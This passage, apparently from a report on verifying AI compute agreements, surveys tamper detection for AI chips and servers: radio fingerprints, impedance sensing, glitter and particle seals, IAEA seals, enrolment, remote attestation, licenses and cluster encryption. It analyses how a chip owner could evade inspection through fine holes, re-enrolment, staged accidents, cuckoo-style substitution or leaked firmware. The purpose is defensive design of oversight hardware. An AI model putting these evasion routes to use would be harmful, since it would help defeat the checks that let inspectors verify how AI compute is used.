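Narrower electrodes help less if the intruder can also work through a narrower hole. In the 2019 design, a hole 0.2 millimeters wide must cut at least one electrode, but a hole 0.1 millimeters wide may miss them all. *The Wiretap Channel* notes that lasers can make holes a few hundredths of a millimeter wide, and that something other than error correction has to protect against these. One option is to put more distance between the cover's surface and the chips, because deep holes have to be wider and the thinnest probes are short. The outer surface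 of the 2019 cover is 7.4 millimeters above the board, and Immler and colleagues estimate that an intruder would need a hole at least 0.5 millimeters wide to reach the chips below.

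## Sensing a whole enclosure by radio, light or electrical impedance

An envelope of electrodes has to surround the circuit board without gaps, which is awkward for a server that needs vents and cables. Several groups have therefore tried to detect intrusion without wrapping the device. They measure radio echoes inside the case, the electrical behavior of a chip's power supply, or a random pattern that an inspector can photograph.

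### Radio echoes inside a metal case

*Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2022) puts two antennas inside a closed metal case. One antenna transmits at a known strength and the other receives. The waves bounce off the walls, boards and cables, so many overlapping copies of the signal reach the receiver. At some frequencies the copies reinforce each other, and at others they nearly cancel. The strength received at each frequency makes up the channel response, which is the fingerprint of the case and its contents. A needle inserted through the lid reflects some of the waves and changes this response.

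The system measures the response once for enrolment and then keeps repeating the measurement. At each frequency it compares the new signal strength a with the enrolled strength b:

d = 1 − 2ab / (a² + b²).

The result is 0 if the two are equal and approaches 1 as they move apart. Halving the signal gives 0.2 whatever its original strength, so weak frequencies count as much as strong ones. The system averages d over all the frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

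To test this, the researchers had a robot lower needles through pre-drilled holes in the lid. In an empty aluminum box, the system detected a needle 0.1 millimeters thick once it was 16 millimeters inside. These were favorable conditions, with just 21 holes, all along the line between the antennas.

A 0.3-millimeter needle had no noticeable effect until it was about 10 millimeters deep, because radio fields are weak near a metal wall. This insensitive layer can be up to a quarter of a wavelength thick, or about 1 to 3.5 centimeters at these frequencies. A server's main board lies close to the floor of the case, so Staat and colleagues think its underside would probably be open to attack, and that only a redesign of the server could fix this.

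### Ten days in a running server

The main test used a standard 19-inch Dell server with its fans running. Internal parts blocked all but 170 of the 636 holes in the lid. The antennas covered some of these poorly, so the researchers limited the test to 117 holes in the well-covered region. For ten days the robot repeatedly inserted a 1-millimeter needle 40 millimeters deep, while the server's workload cycled between zero and maximum about every three hours.

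Fans and heat changed the response even without a needle. It shifted when the power supply's fans started and again when the server booted, and during the long test it rose and fell with the workload. The researchers therefore took 300 measurements of the untouched server under varying loads and discarded the 30 percent of frequencies that fluctuated most. A factory could do the same for every unit because it requires no trial attacks.

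The system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the 117 positions, depending on the day, when it used a laboratory instrument, and at 90 to 108 when it used radio chips that cost less than $5 each. The researchers chose the threshold afterwards to exclude every reading from the untouched server, so neither version could produce a false alarm. A product would need a threshold fixed in advance, and it would have to avoid false alarms for much longer, since five years of service is about 180 times as long as this test. The detection rates also leave out the 53 holes where coverage was poor. If the system would have missed the needle at all of them, its best result falls from 99 percent of the tested positions to 68 percent of all the places a needle could reach.

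Both systems are also slow. The laboratory instrument took a quarter of a second for each measurement, and the system averaged ten of them, so an alarm could take 2.5 seconds. The cheap chips would need 7 seconds. Staat and colleagues had not tried to make either system fast. They also left for later work the case of an intruder using a mostly plastic probe, which would disturb the radio waves less than a metal needle.

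A hole in a coating or an electrode cover permanently changes the fingerprint, but the 2.5-millimeter holes in the server lid had a negligible effect on how well the case contained radio waves. Once the needle was out, a new anti-tamper radio measurement would probably show nothing wrong. The lasting record has to come from the tamper response, such as an erased key, so the radio, like a mesh, needs a battery and has to run all the time.

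The method makes repairs easier. A technician can open the case, replace a part, close it and enrol the new response, whereas cutting open a mesh destroys it. But an owner who could enrol a new response without anyone else's approval could also do so after tampering, so on an AI server under inspection, enrolment would have to require the inspector's approval.

### A reflecting surface with secret settings

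Staat and colleagues assumed that an intruder could not predict how a needle would change the radio response. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues (2025) considered a more capable intruder, who builds or simulates a copy of the computer to learn the needle's effect, then transmits a signal that cancels that effect at the receiver. This threat is realistic for AI servers, because an owner may have thousands of nearly identical machines to practice on.

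The defense is a reconfigurable intelligent surface, a circuit board with 64 small reflectors inside the case. Each reflector can leave a radio wave as it is or invert it, so the surface has 2⁶⁴ possible settings, each of which changes how the waves travel around the case. The system records reference responses for a set of these settings, then switches among them in secret. An intruder who doesn't know the current setting can't tell which signal to transmit.

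The researchers tested the idea by inserting a 0.3-millimeter needle 20 millimeters deep into a desktop computer at 250 positions. They calculated the effect of the canceling signal from their measurements rather than transmitting one. Without secret settings, the cancellation brought the readings close to those of an untouched computer. With secret settings, the intruder could at best cancel the needle's average effect over many settings. Against this attack, the system missed fewer than 10 percent of insertions when it used a band of frequencies 320 megahertz wide, as the newest Wi-Fi does.

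This intruder was unrealistically strong in one respect, because the calculation put the canceling signal straight into the receiver. A real intruder would have to synchronize the signal with the system's transmissions and correct for the signal's path into the case, so cancellation may be difficult even without the surface.

The surface also helps when the system is limited to a narrow band. The original system used a band 7 gigahertz wide, which overlaps frequencies that regulators reserve for other uses. In the desktop computer, the system missed no needles with the full band but missed 77 percent with a band of 20 megahertz. Choosing a surface setting that makes the received signal as weak as possible reduced the misses considerably. The signal is weakest when many reflections cancel almost exactly, and even a thin needle can disturb that cancellation.

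Choosing a different setting reduces interference from a fan. The researchers searched for a setting that kept the response steady while the fan ran, and compared it with random settings, again using a 20-megahertz band.

| Surface setting | Fan | Threshold | False alarms | Needles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Off | Set with fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Random | On | Set with fan off | 83% | 7% |
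| Random | On | Set with fan on | 0% | 77% |
| Chosen to suit the fan | Off | Set with fan off | 0% | 25% |
| Chosen to suit the fan | On | Set with fan off | 2.4% | 20% |
| Chosen to suit the fan | On | Set with fan on | 0% | 23% |

The improvement is large, but the system still missed about one needle in five in a computer with a single fan running. At a false-alarm rate of 2.4 percent, an untouched device would also destroy its key after about 40 measurements on average. The higher threshold avoided this during the test and missed only slightly more needles.

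Shaygan Tabar and colleagues tested secret settings and well-chosen settings separately. A product would need both at once, so it would have to find many settings that suit the fan and switch among them unpredictably. They leave this to future work. They also suggest that a remote inspector could name a random setting and check the device's response to it, though nobody yet knows whether the responses would be hard enough to predict.

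### Impedance at the back of a chip

Radio protects the space inside a case, but an intruder may be more interested in one chip, and a coating would leave the back of that chip exposed. An intruder who removes the cooler can use a laser or a sensitive camera to observe the working transistors through the silicon, often without cutting into the chip. In *BackMon*, Mosavirik and Tajik (2024) tried to detect, from inside the chip, when the cooler is removed.

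Their method measures the chip's power distribution network, the conductors and capacitors that deliver current to the transistors. When the chip draws more current, its supply voltage drops slightly. The size of the drop for a given increase in current is the network's impedance:

impedance ≈ change in voltage / change in current.

If drawing an extra ampere lowers the voltage by 20 millivolts, the impedance is 20 milliohms. One circuit on the chip is designed to waste power in a regular rhythm while another measures the voltage. Repeating this at many frequencies gives a curve of impedance against frequency, which is the fingerprint.

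Removing the cooler changes the curve even though the cooler has no electrical connection to this network. According to Mosavirik and Tajik, this happens because a large piece of metal affects the electromagnetic fields around nearby conductors, and because a chip without its cooler gets hotter, which changes the electrical properties of the materials.

They tested one commercial circuit board whose main chip was an FPGA, which users can rewire through software, so they could add the measuring circuits without manufacturing a new chip. They switched off the fan, then removed the fan, the metal fins and the plate that spreads the heat, in that order. At each stage they measured the curve 110 times, and they repeated the experiment at −5, 5, 25 and 45 °C. At 25 °C, two sets of measurements of the untouched board taken on different days differed by at most 2.12 milliohms. At all four temperatures,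 every stage of the removal changed the curve clearly more than this kind of normal variation did.

However, the sensor reacted in the first stage, when the fan was stopped but nothing had been removed. It is therefore probably detecting heat, at least in part, and a broken fan could look like an attack. An intruder who kept the chip cool in some other way might cause a smaller change. Mosavirik and Tajik reply that impedance, unlike temperature, stays almost constant whatever the chip is computing, but this experiment did not vary the workload.

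They also argue that putting the cooler back would not restore the original curve, because the glue would spread differently and the parts would sit in slightly different positions. If so, the chip could detect, without a battery, that the cooler had been removed while the chip was off. They did not test this, and they did not thin the silicon, which some attacks require. A full scan takes seconds, so it is better suited to a check at start-up than to responding to an attack in progress.

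### Glitter and reflective particles

An optical pattern uses no power between inspections. The glitter-filled resin that Moeskops tested for a 2024 thesis is a partial exception, because its built-in camera needs power to take each picture. The resin also fills the case, leaving no room for airflow. Moeskops drilled only directly above the camera and did not test whether someone could remove the resin, alter the electronics and put the resin back.

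A much simpler version protects a laptop's screws. Motherboard's *It'll take more than glitter nail polish to stop snooping* describes a talk in which the security researchers Michaud and Lackey recommended covering the screws with glitter nail polish and photographing them. To check for tampering, the owner takes a new photograph and switches quickly between the two, so that any speck that has moved appears to jump. Astronomers call this technique blink comparison.

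The inspector needs only a camera, but must be sure that nobody has replaced the original photograph. Distrust's *Tamper evidence methods*, a guide to sealing computer equipment in bags of random filler, recommends photographing both sides of the sealed bag with a digital camera and a Polaroid, then storing the digital pictures with a cryptographic signature.

According to Lifehacker, Michaud and Lackey recommended glitter because they thought almost anyone could copy an ordinary security sticker or open it cleanly within minutes. But a contestant in a 2018 tampering contest got past a glitter nail-polish seal, according to Hack Liberty. The polish contained fairly large pieces of glitter in only two colors, and a finer, denser pattern would have been harder to defeat.

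Sandia National Laboratories, a US government nuclear weapons laboratory, developed a more sophisticated version in the 1990s for arms control. Inspectors would apply a patch of clear adhesive containing reflective mineral particles to each weapon that a treaty limited. Smartt, Sinclair and Sweatt write in *Non-Contact Handheld Reader for Reflective Particle Tags* that each tag has thousands of microscopic particles, and that the reader checks both their positions and the directions they face. An early reader attached to a frame around the tag and lit it from four angles. The particles flash differently at each angle, so a forger can't copy the tag by printing a photograph of it.

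The weapons would stay with their owner between inspections, as AI chips would. Tolk, in *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*, says the tags were meant to resist copying and transfer even after years under the control of a very determined adversary. Smartt and colleagues describe them as hard to counterfeit. Both assessments come from the laboratory that invented the tag. A tag also protects only the spot it covers. A tag placed across the joint between a lid and a case can show that someone lifted the lid, but not that someone drilled through the side.

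### Seals in nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the most practical experience with records of this kind, and verified 27,900 seals in 2021. Its traditional seal, in use since the 1960s, is a small copper and brass capsule that closes over the ends of a wire loop. The loop passes through a door or lid, so nobody can open the door or lid without cutting the wire or opening the capsule. Staff scratch a random pattern inside each seal before sending it into the field. At the next visit, the inspector examines the wire, cuts it and takes the seal back to headquarters in Vienna, where staff check the pattern.

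The IAEA planned to expand its use of a replacement seal from 2023. The seal is made of aluminum and polycarbonate, has unique patterns etched into its parts, and needs no battery. Inspectors carry a handheld reader and reference photographs, so they can check the seal on the spot without removing it. The reader also records the time and place of each check. In an AI data center, checking seals on the spot would let an inspector investigate a suspicious server before leaving the building.

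Seals become less secure with time. White, Parada and colleagues (2024), in *Puck Passive Loop Seal*, give two reasons. The longer a seal stays in place, the more time an adversary has to plan an attack on it, and the longer an agency uses the same design, the longer an adversary can exploit any weakness in it. White and colleagues recommend replacing individual seals periodically, even those that appear intact.

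Their own seal, developed at Sandia, is a clear plastic disc 3 centimeters wide. It contains colored beads soaked in a chemical that turns black on contact with oxygen. The random arrangement of the beads identifies the seal. A hole in the shell lets in air, which permanently blackens the beads, so an inspector can see the damage without an instrument. In tests, the beads turned black within two hours after the researchers drilled a 1.6-millimeter hole.

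Of 83 prototypes, one turned black by itself and four more when the researchers inserted the wire. The others slowly darkened at room temperature, and after three or four months some were dark enough for an inspector to suspect tampering. At 55 °C they darkened visibly within four days, so the present version would be a poor choice near a server's hot exhaust. White and colleagues traced the problem to the rubbery plugs around the wire. Discs without plugs stayed fresh for more than four months, but they can't hold a wire.

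### Enclosures that bruise

Nuclear inspectors use tamper-indicating enclosures, which cover the whole item and show damage anywhere on their surface, because a seal on a door can't show a hole in the wall beside it. The simplest is a box of anodized aluminum, whose thin, hard outer layer is difficult to repair invisibly. The inspector must search the entire surface for small flaws. In *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures with Visually Obvious Tamper Response*, Smartt, Feng and colleagues consider some existing methods slow and subjective.

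Sandia National Laboratories' *Bruised and bleeding* describes a prototype container that changes color when someone drills into it. The Sandia researchers want a material that changes color dramatically and permanently wherever someone penetrates it, and that a manufacturer could 3D-print or spray onto an existing case. Such a material would make inspection faster and leave less to the inspector's judgment, but it would not reveal an intruder who reaches in through a vent without touching the wall.

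The table compares these methods. Its third column gives the smallest intrusion that researchers clearly detected, so the entries come from very different tests.

| Method | What it senses | Smallest intrusion detected | Power | Openings for air and cables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-tamper radio | Radio echoes in a metal case | 0.1 mm needle in an empty box; 1 mm needle in a running server | Constant, with a battery | Worked in an ordinary server with fans |
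| Radio with reflecting surface | The same, under changing settings | 0.3 mm needle, though it missed about one in five with a fan on | Constant, with a battery | Worked in a desktop computer with a fan |
| BackMon | Impedance of a chip's power supply | Stopping or removing the fan | Only while measuring | Needs no enclosure |
| Glitter in resin | Picture from a built-in camera | 1 mm hole | Only while measuring | Needs a filled, lightproof case |
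| Glitter or reflective tag on a joint | Random pattern | Movement of the pattern; cannot detect holes elsewhere | None | Allows them but does not guard them |
| Sandia's disc seal | Air entering the seal | 1.6 mm hole in the seal itself | None | Allows them but does not guard them |

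## Can an opened device be made to pass as unopened?

The case for these devices is that an owner who has opened one cannot restore it well enough to pass a later inspection. The argument has three premises:

1. Opening the device changes whatever its sensors measure by more than ordinary noise does, so the device erases its key or can no longer derive it.
2. The owner cannot recover the old key or fingerprint, and has no copy or recording to use instead.
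3. The inspector has a trustworthy record of the original device, and can tell that an answer comes from the device under inspection.

If all of this is true, an opened device fails its next inspection. That conclusion follows from the premises, so it can be wrong only if one of them is false. Hardware researchers have worked mostly on sensing, but an inspector may have more trouble with the records and with knowing which device is responding.

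### Whether opening leaves a measurable change

Drilling tests on electrode covers support the claim about sensing fairly well for unrepaired holes, which spoiled many more readings than heat did. After a careful repair, however, the damage was uncomfortably close to the effect of a hot day. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* describes the choice between sensitivity and tolerance as a dilemma.

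Greater damage can also change a sensor's readings less. In one test, Immler and colleagues made a hole that cut one electrode of a transmitting pair, and the pair's readings changed by more than 10,000 points. A slightly wider hole cut the other electrode too, and the change fell to just under 4,000. The circuit measures the difference between the two electrodes, so similar damage to both partly restored the balance. That is still a change of about eight intervals, and measuring the full capacitances would also have triggered the alarm. But a designer can't assume that a sensor that detects small damage will detect large damage more easily.

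An owner might instead try to take the whole cover off and put it back. Immler and colleagues expect this to fail because the cover's material is suited to bending only once. Bending it back would crack the copper tracks, and the solid copper shield would hide the cracks from anyone without X-ray equipment. An owner might also patch the cover with a piece of a second one. The researchers could not try this because their laser was unsuitable for cutting the material, but they found differences between covers from two manufacturers, and even between batches, so they think a patch would be noticeable. These expectations are sensible and informed by knowledge of the material, but they are not test results, and a state could afford the right laser and plenty of spare covers.

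Certification does not settle whether an opened device can pass as unopened, since a device could earn a high rating without recording every entry that matters in an inspection. According to Immler and colleagues, evaluators do not count a hole by itself as an attack. They assume that some attack is always possible and score how much effort an intruder needs to exploit the device. This suits a bank, since a hole that exposes no keys does it very little harm. An inspector would still want to know about the hole, because the owner may have drilled it to practice for the next device.

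### Copies of the key

A perfect enclosure doesn't help if the owner copied the key before opening it, and faulty software can leak a key without anyone touching the case. Smith and Weingart consider a hypothetical flaw, found a few months after a card goes on sale, that gives any program full control of the card. The maker sends out a fix, and each card that installs it signs a receipt. The receipt proves very little, because a hostile program could have copied the private key before the fix arrived, and anyone with the copy can sign receipts on any computer.

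The 4758 prevents this with a microcontroller that controls access to the key memory. It keeps a number that Smith and Weingart call a trust ratchet. Restarting the card sets the number to zero and makes the processor start with permanent code. That code raises the number before it starts the next program, which raises it again before starting a less trusted one. No program can lower the number. The microcontroller blocks each page of key memory once the number passes that page's limit, so a bank's application can't read the card's main signing key even if it takes over the whole processor.

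The card also replaces this key pair whenever it updates the software that uses it. It signs a certificate for the new key with the old one, listing the software versions involved, and then deletes the old key. An inspector who later learns that one version was faulty can work out which keys that version could have read. AI accelerators would need something similar if their control software changed while they were in service.

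A device that derives its key from a PUF is also vulnerable while it reads the PUF. Petrie and Aarne point out that the secret then travels along wires and sits in registers, where a skilled intruder might capture it. They suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach those wires without first destroying the PUF.

*PUFs at a Glance* (Rührmair and Holcomb, 2014) describes laboratory work that undermined the assumption that ordinary silicon PUFs are tamper-evident. The result does not carry over directly to envelopes, because the random structure is in a different place. In an ordinary silicon PUF, the structure is a small group of memory cells or wires inside the chip. An intruder can approach it through unmeasured material, and can reach the rest of the chip without going near it. An envelope surrounds the circuit that measures it, so an intruder has to go through the random structure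 to reach that circuit.

With either kind of PUF, an inspector who checked only signatures would accept answers from any computer holding a stolen key. Also comparing the device's case with an earlier photograph of its particle pattern would give the inspector a separate chance to notice a substitution.

The manufacturer might even have a copy of the secret from the start. According to Rührmair and Holcomb, the most common use of silicon PUFs assumes that the manufacturer can learn the secret during a protected set-up phase, but that an attacker who later has the device can't. They see some tension between these two assumptions, though a manufacturer can disable the access after set-up. For a chip under inspection, this is one more reason to keep the secret inside the device, since the manufacturer may be in the owner's own country.

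### Trusting the enrolment

Smith and Weingart warn that holding a secret key shows a device is genuine and untampered only if the device was genuine and intact when it created the key, and nobody else knew the key at that moment. The cryptography must also not have weakened since then, and the device must not have leaked the key during use.

A buyer has to rely on the manufacturer for much of this, but Smith and Weingart suggest some checks. The buyer can open a random sample of cards and compare the circuits and software with the design documents. To guard against a factory that certifies fakes, the buyer can set up a separate certifying authority and accept only cards which that authority has approved. The buyer can also tell each card to generate a new key after delivery, which makes any copy of the old key at the factory useless. This works only if the card's software does generate a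 new key, which the buyer can check in the sample.

Rival governments might not accept one company's list of public keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party that monitors the chips' manufacture publish its own list. Anyone could then compare the lists, and a key that appeared on only one of them would need explaining.

The record can also go wrong later, if a device is enrolled again in the field. Immler and colleagues mention this as a remedy for aging, but as with anti-tamper radio, it is risky for an inspector because the new enrolment would include any hole already in the cover. The 4758's method of replacing keys suggests a safeguard. A device could accept a new enrolment only while it can still derive the old key, and use the old key to sign the new one. This would allow a new enrolment for a cover that had drifted a little, but not for one that had already failed.

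An owner who could re-enrol a device at will might still avoid detection by making a series of alterations, each small enough for the error-correcting code to repair, and re-enrolling the device after each one. The inspector should therefore approve every re-enrolment, preferably in person, and the device should include the number of re-enrolments in its signed reports.

### Why IBM would not revive erased cards

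Smith and Weingart say that false alarms, such as those triggered by cold storage, are arguably inevitable because a card can't easily delay its response until the outcome of an attack is clear. They had a commercial requirement to save hardware whenever possible, so they looked for a way to return erased cards to service.

It is hard to tell an erased but intact card from one that somebody has opened, altered and rebuilt, since neither still holds a secret that could authenticate it. Smith and Weingart call the problem basically unsolvable, because a dedicated adversary can see every feature of an intact, erased card and build a fake to match.

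They also feared that a card someone had opened, modified and reassembled might look perfect enough to fool trained analysts. The people who handle a card are also often the wrong people to examine it. The customer who unpacks it probably lacks the skill, and may be the attacker. The manufacturer has the skill but may not want to be liable for declaring a tampered card clean.

Smith and Weingart designed a compromise that would allow an erased card to be revived. One component in the card holds a second set of secrets that survive erasure, and a trusted authority can use them to recognize the card. But an adversary could take the component apart, extract these secrets and build a fake that the authority would accept. Revival therefore destroys all the secrets in the card and leaves it without a certified key. Before the card can authenticate itself again, a certifying authority has to reinitialize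 it and issue a new certificate, in which the authority can warn that the card is only "allegedly" untampered. This way, a revived card could never pass as one that had kept its key all along. IBM's support team still thought that authenticating erased cards was too difficult and a mistake too risky, and decided not to offer revival.

The argument against revival assumes that the adversary can reproduce whatever they can see. That is fair for ordinary circuits and packaging, but not for a PUF. Suppose an inspector photographed a random pattern of particles in the potting when the card was new. The pattern would remain after a dead battery erased the key, but a card with new potting would have a different one. Comparing two photographs takes less judgment than looking for signs of expert reassembly. Immler and colleagues also expect an examiner to notice differences in the potting's particle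 mix.

This makes the problem easier but does not remove it. If an intruder made a hole too small to disturb the pattern, the inspector would give a fresh key to a tampered device. A cautious inspector would follow IBM and refuse to revive the device, or at least record the revival in the new certificate.

### A missing key proves only an alarm

An opened device should fail its inspection, but many devices that fail may never have been tampered with. Suppose an agreement covers 100,000 devices, and 0.5 percent of them, or 500, erase their keys each year for innocent reasons. If the owner also breaks into 20, the inspector finds 520 devices with erased keys, and the owner has opened only about one in 26 of them. Accusing the owner over any particular device would almost always be wrong.

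The total would not reveal the 20 intrusions either, because the number of innocent alarms, which averages 500 a year, would typically vary by about 22 from year to year by chance alone. The table shows how this depends on the rate of innocent alarms, with 20 intrusions in every row.

| Innocent alarms per year | Devices they disable | Typical chance variation | Share of dead devices that the owner opened |
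|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 31 | 2% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 22 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10 | 17% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 3 | 67% |

Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be rare to avoid disrupting the owner's work. Rare false alarms would also make intrusions much easier to notice. At a rate of 0.01 percent, 20 extra dead devices would be unmistakable if the inspector knew the normal rate.

Accidental alarms are also likely to come in clusters, which makes the count even less informative. One truck that gets too cold could disable a whole shipment. According to Immler and colleagues, manufacturers typically send battery-backed modules by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs, because conditions in transit make false alarms more likely. An owner could use a real accident as cover for opening a few devices from the affected batch, or could stage one. The device's own record of which sensor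 raised the alarm would not be reliable evidence, because anyone who had opened the device could have changed it. Signed temperature reports from before the alarm are more trustworthy, but they would show only that the device got cold, not why.

The agreement would therefore work better if the inspector didn't have to decide which dead devices the owner opened. It could require the owner to hand over every dead device within a few days, and treat any device that neither answers nor reaches the inspector as a violation, whatever caused the alarm. At the end of the year, the inspector should have 520 surrendered devices and valid answers from the other 99,480.

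Without such a rule, the 500 devices with innocent alarms would be more useful to the owner than the 20 it broke into. Those 500 have already lost their keys, so the owner could open them at leisure, practice on them, and try to put them to work outside the agreement. With the rule, the owner loses every device it opens.

The inspector must make sure the owner hands over real accelerators, not empty cases. An erased device can't identify itself with a signature, but the inspector can examine the chip inside and compare the case with its recorded pattern, if it has one.

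The owner may still learn something from the 20 devices before handing them over, so the inspector might want experts to take some devices apart. If they examined 50 of the 520 at random and always recognized an intrusion, they would have an 87 percent chance of finding at least one. If they recognized only half of the intrusions, the chance would fall to about 63 percent. If they also mistook 2 percent of the intact devices for tampered ones, they would report, on average, one real intrusion and one false one, which is poor evidence for accusing a government.

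Repairs can similarly disguise tampering, because a technician has a good reason to open a server. Petrie and Aarne suggest maintenance rules to prevent this. One simple rule would be to treat any repair inside the enclosure as a surrender, after which a party the inspector trusts does the work and re-enrols the device.

### Asking from a distance and asking in person

Counting working devices is useful only if the inspector knows which device is answering. Smith and Weingart describe a security officer with two devices, one genuine and one maliciously altered. The genuine device's ability to receive genuine updates does not help if the officer can never tell the two apart.

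A remote inspector is in much the same position. Parno, in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*, calls the problem the cuckoo attack. Many computers contain a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). In the attack, malicious software on the user's computer forwards each question to a genuine TPM in a machine the attacker controls, then passes back the answer. The answer has a valid signature and includes the random number the user just sent. The TPM's certificate shows that a genuine TPM signed the answer, but not that this TPM is inside the user's computer.

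A registry with a separate public key for each AI chip limits this kind of deception. One chip can't respond in place of another that has lost its key, and the inspector would notice if the same key were used for two chips. But the registry does not show where each chip is. An owner could fill the monitored racks with unregistered accelerators and keep the registered ones in a storeroom. The registered chips would still respond to every request, and their reports of having done almost no work would be accurate.

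Parno explains that disconnecting the computer from the network does not solve the problem for a TPM, which has little protection against physical attack. An attacker can extract the key from one TPM and give it to the malicious software, which then needs no outside help. A good enclosure would make an AI chip's key much harder to extract, so disconnecting the chip from the network would be more worthwhile. The inspector would still have to rule out a hidden cable to another chip nearby.

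An inspector could also check that the answering chip is close by, as *Catching the Cuckoo* (Fink and colleagues, 2011) proposes. In principle, the inspector could time the reply, because a signal from a distant chip takes longer to arrive. Parno considered this infeasible with the TPMs of the day, which took half a second or more to identify themselves, and the time varied considerably. To show that a chip was within 10 meters, the inspector would have to measure the delay to within about 67 billionths of a second. A new chip could make this possible by returning a few bits immediately and signing a record of the exchange afterwards.

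Parno also suggested a special port that connects directly to the security chip. Manufacturers would have to agree on a new connector, which Parno thought unlikely in the near term for ordinary computers. That is less of an obstacle for AI chips if their manufacturers are already redesigning them for inspection. The port's wiring would have to stay inside the enclosure all the way to the inspector's plug, or the owner could divert it.

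A cheaper option is a barcode on the case that contains a short digest of the chip's identity. A user can photograph the barcode and compare the digest with the chip's answers. Parno notes that an attacker could cover or replace the barcode on a public machine. The owner of an AI chip would have months at a time to do the same, so the barcode would need its own protection, such as a tag of reflective particles over it.

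An inspector on site can therefore check things that a remote request cannot. They can count the accelerators in the racks, connect directly to some of them and compare their cases with photographs. They can also ask for a restart, which makes a device with a battery-free envelope derive its key from the envelope's current condition. But nobody could do this for 100,000 devices every day, whereas a remote request takes almost no effort and can show within minutes that a key is gone.

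Choosing devices at random makes up for part of the difference. If the owner had substituted 1,000 of the 100,000 devices, an inspector who checked 300 would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Visits therefore suit Petrie and Aarne's standard for verification, that nobody should be able to tamper with a large number of chips unnoticed. They are much less likely to detect a small number of substitutions. If the owner had substituted only 20 devices, an inspector who checked 1,000 would have an 18 percent chance of finding at least one, and would have to check 10,000 to raise that chance to 88 percent.

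## What losing its key does to an AI chip

A bank buys a hardware security module (HSM) to use the keys inside it, so a module that has erased them is useless until someone reloads them. An AI chip multiplies large tables of numbers, which requires no secret key. If opening the chip erases its key, the chip may still compute as fast as before.

Whether erasing the key is enough depends on the purpose of the enclosure. It is enough to protect secrets, such as a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), if the chip stored them in encrypted form and also clears its working memory. It is also enough to reveal tampering, because an inspector who asks for a signature won't get one. But erasing a signing key does not by itself stop the owner from using the chip for forbidden training, because an owner who has openly left an agreement no longer needs signatures.

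### Missing signals and expired licenses

The "all OK" signal that Petrie and Aarne propose lets an inspector learn without a visit that a chip has lost its key. Every hour, for example, a chip might sign a message containing the time and a running count, which would prevent the owner from replaying old messages. A chip without its key couldn't sign the next message, so the inspector would notice within an hour. A broken cable would also stop the messages, so the owner would need a fixed period in which to restore the signal or hand over the chip.

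A chip that goes silent keeps running at full speed unless it needs an operating license. A licensed chip runs for a limited time and then stops unless it receives a new signed permission, which the issuer can withhold if the chip has gone silent. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggest a similar rule for software updates, under which a chip would stop working if it had not installed one for, say, three months. A shorter period stops an opened chip sooner but gives honest owners more work. If the chip measures the period in clock cycles, an owner could leave chips idle to save up time for later.

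The main weakness is that the circuit that enforces the license may be a separate part inside the enclosure. An owner who has opened the enclosure could then try to remove the circuit.

### Firmware locked to the key

Firmware is the low-level software that a chip needs to start and run. If the chip stores its firmware encrypted under the enclosure's key, losing the key stops the chip from starting. O'Gara and colleagues note that some commercial HSMs already respond to tampering this way. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggest a cruder version for early systems, in which the sensors trigger erasure of the memory that holds the first instructions the chip runs.

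Petrie and Aarne object that chips of the same model can all run the same firmware, so an owner needs only one copy to revive every chip they open, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Even without a leak, one successful intrusion into a running chip could be enough, because the chip has to decrypt its firmware to use it. If the manufacturer sold the same accelerator elsewhere without an enclosure, the owner might get the firmware from one of those.

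One response is to encrypt data that differs from chip to chip. Factories measure calibration constants for individual chips, such as the settings that keep a fast data connection reliable. O'Gara and colleagues suggest deleting these constants to deactivate a chip. One chip's constants might not work in another, in which case a single leak would no longer be enough to restore every chip.

However, an owner who obtained the factory's tuning procedure could measure the constants again. The procedure could leak as easily as the firmware, but the owner would have to carry it out on every chip, perhaps with special equipment. The protection would be weak if most chips could run on an average set of constants and be only a little slower. A manufacturer could test this cheaply by loading the wrong constants into some of its own chips.

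Another defense is to build the chip to accept only firmware encrypted for that particular chip. Secure boot, the usual safeguard, checks only that the manufacturer signed the firmware, so a leaked genuine copy would pass. To run a leaked copy despite the stricter check, the owner would also have to alter the start-up circuits on the accelerator itself, which is much harder than copying a file.

### Exclusion from the cluster

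Training a large model takes many chips that constantly exchange data. Petrie and Aarne mention that Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 Nvidia H100s, and that DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for its V3 model. A chip that can't communicate with the others is of little use for this work, so Petrie and Aarne propose encrypting the connections:

1. The operator declares which chips will send data to which others.
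2. A trusted processor beside each accelerator looks up the public keys of the chips it will send to. It can also ask an outside authority for approval.
3. It creates a random session key, encrypts a copy for each approved recipient and sends it.
4. Each recipient decrypts the session key with its own private key and uses it to read the incoming data.

If AI chips encrypt the traffic between them, a chip that has lost its private key can't read anything the others send. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast connections to its neighbors would take computation equal to about 3 percent of what the chip can perform.

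This keeps an opened chip out of a compliant cluster, but an owner with 5,000 opened chips could try to connect them without encryption. Petrie and Aarne's design makes this harder by placing the trusted processor on the only path for data into the accelerator. If that processor is on a network card, though, the owner could open the enclosure and replace the card. O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing components, so that each part checks the identities of the others and won't work in a new combination. The accelerator would then have to do some of the checking. Exclusion also does little to stop an owner from running an existing model that fits on a few chips.

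An intruder who captures the keys from a live chip could read or forge data from every chip that had been sending to it, because each sender uses the same session key for all its recipients. The chip must therefore erase its keys before the intruder reaches them.

### Seconds and milliseconds

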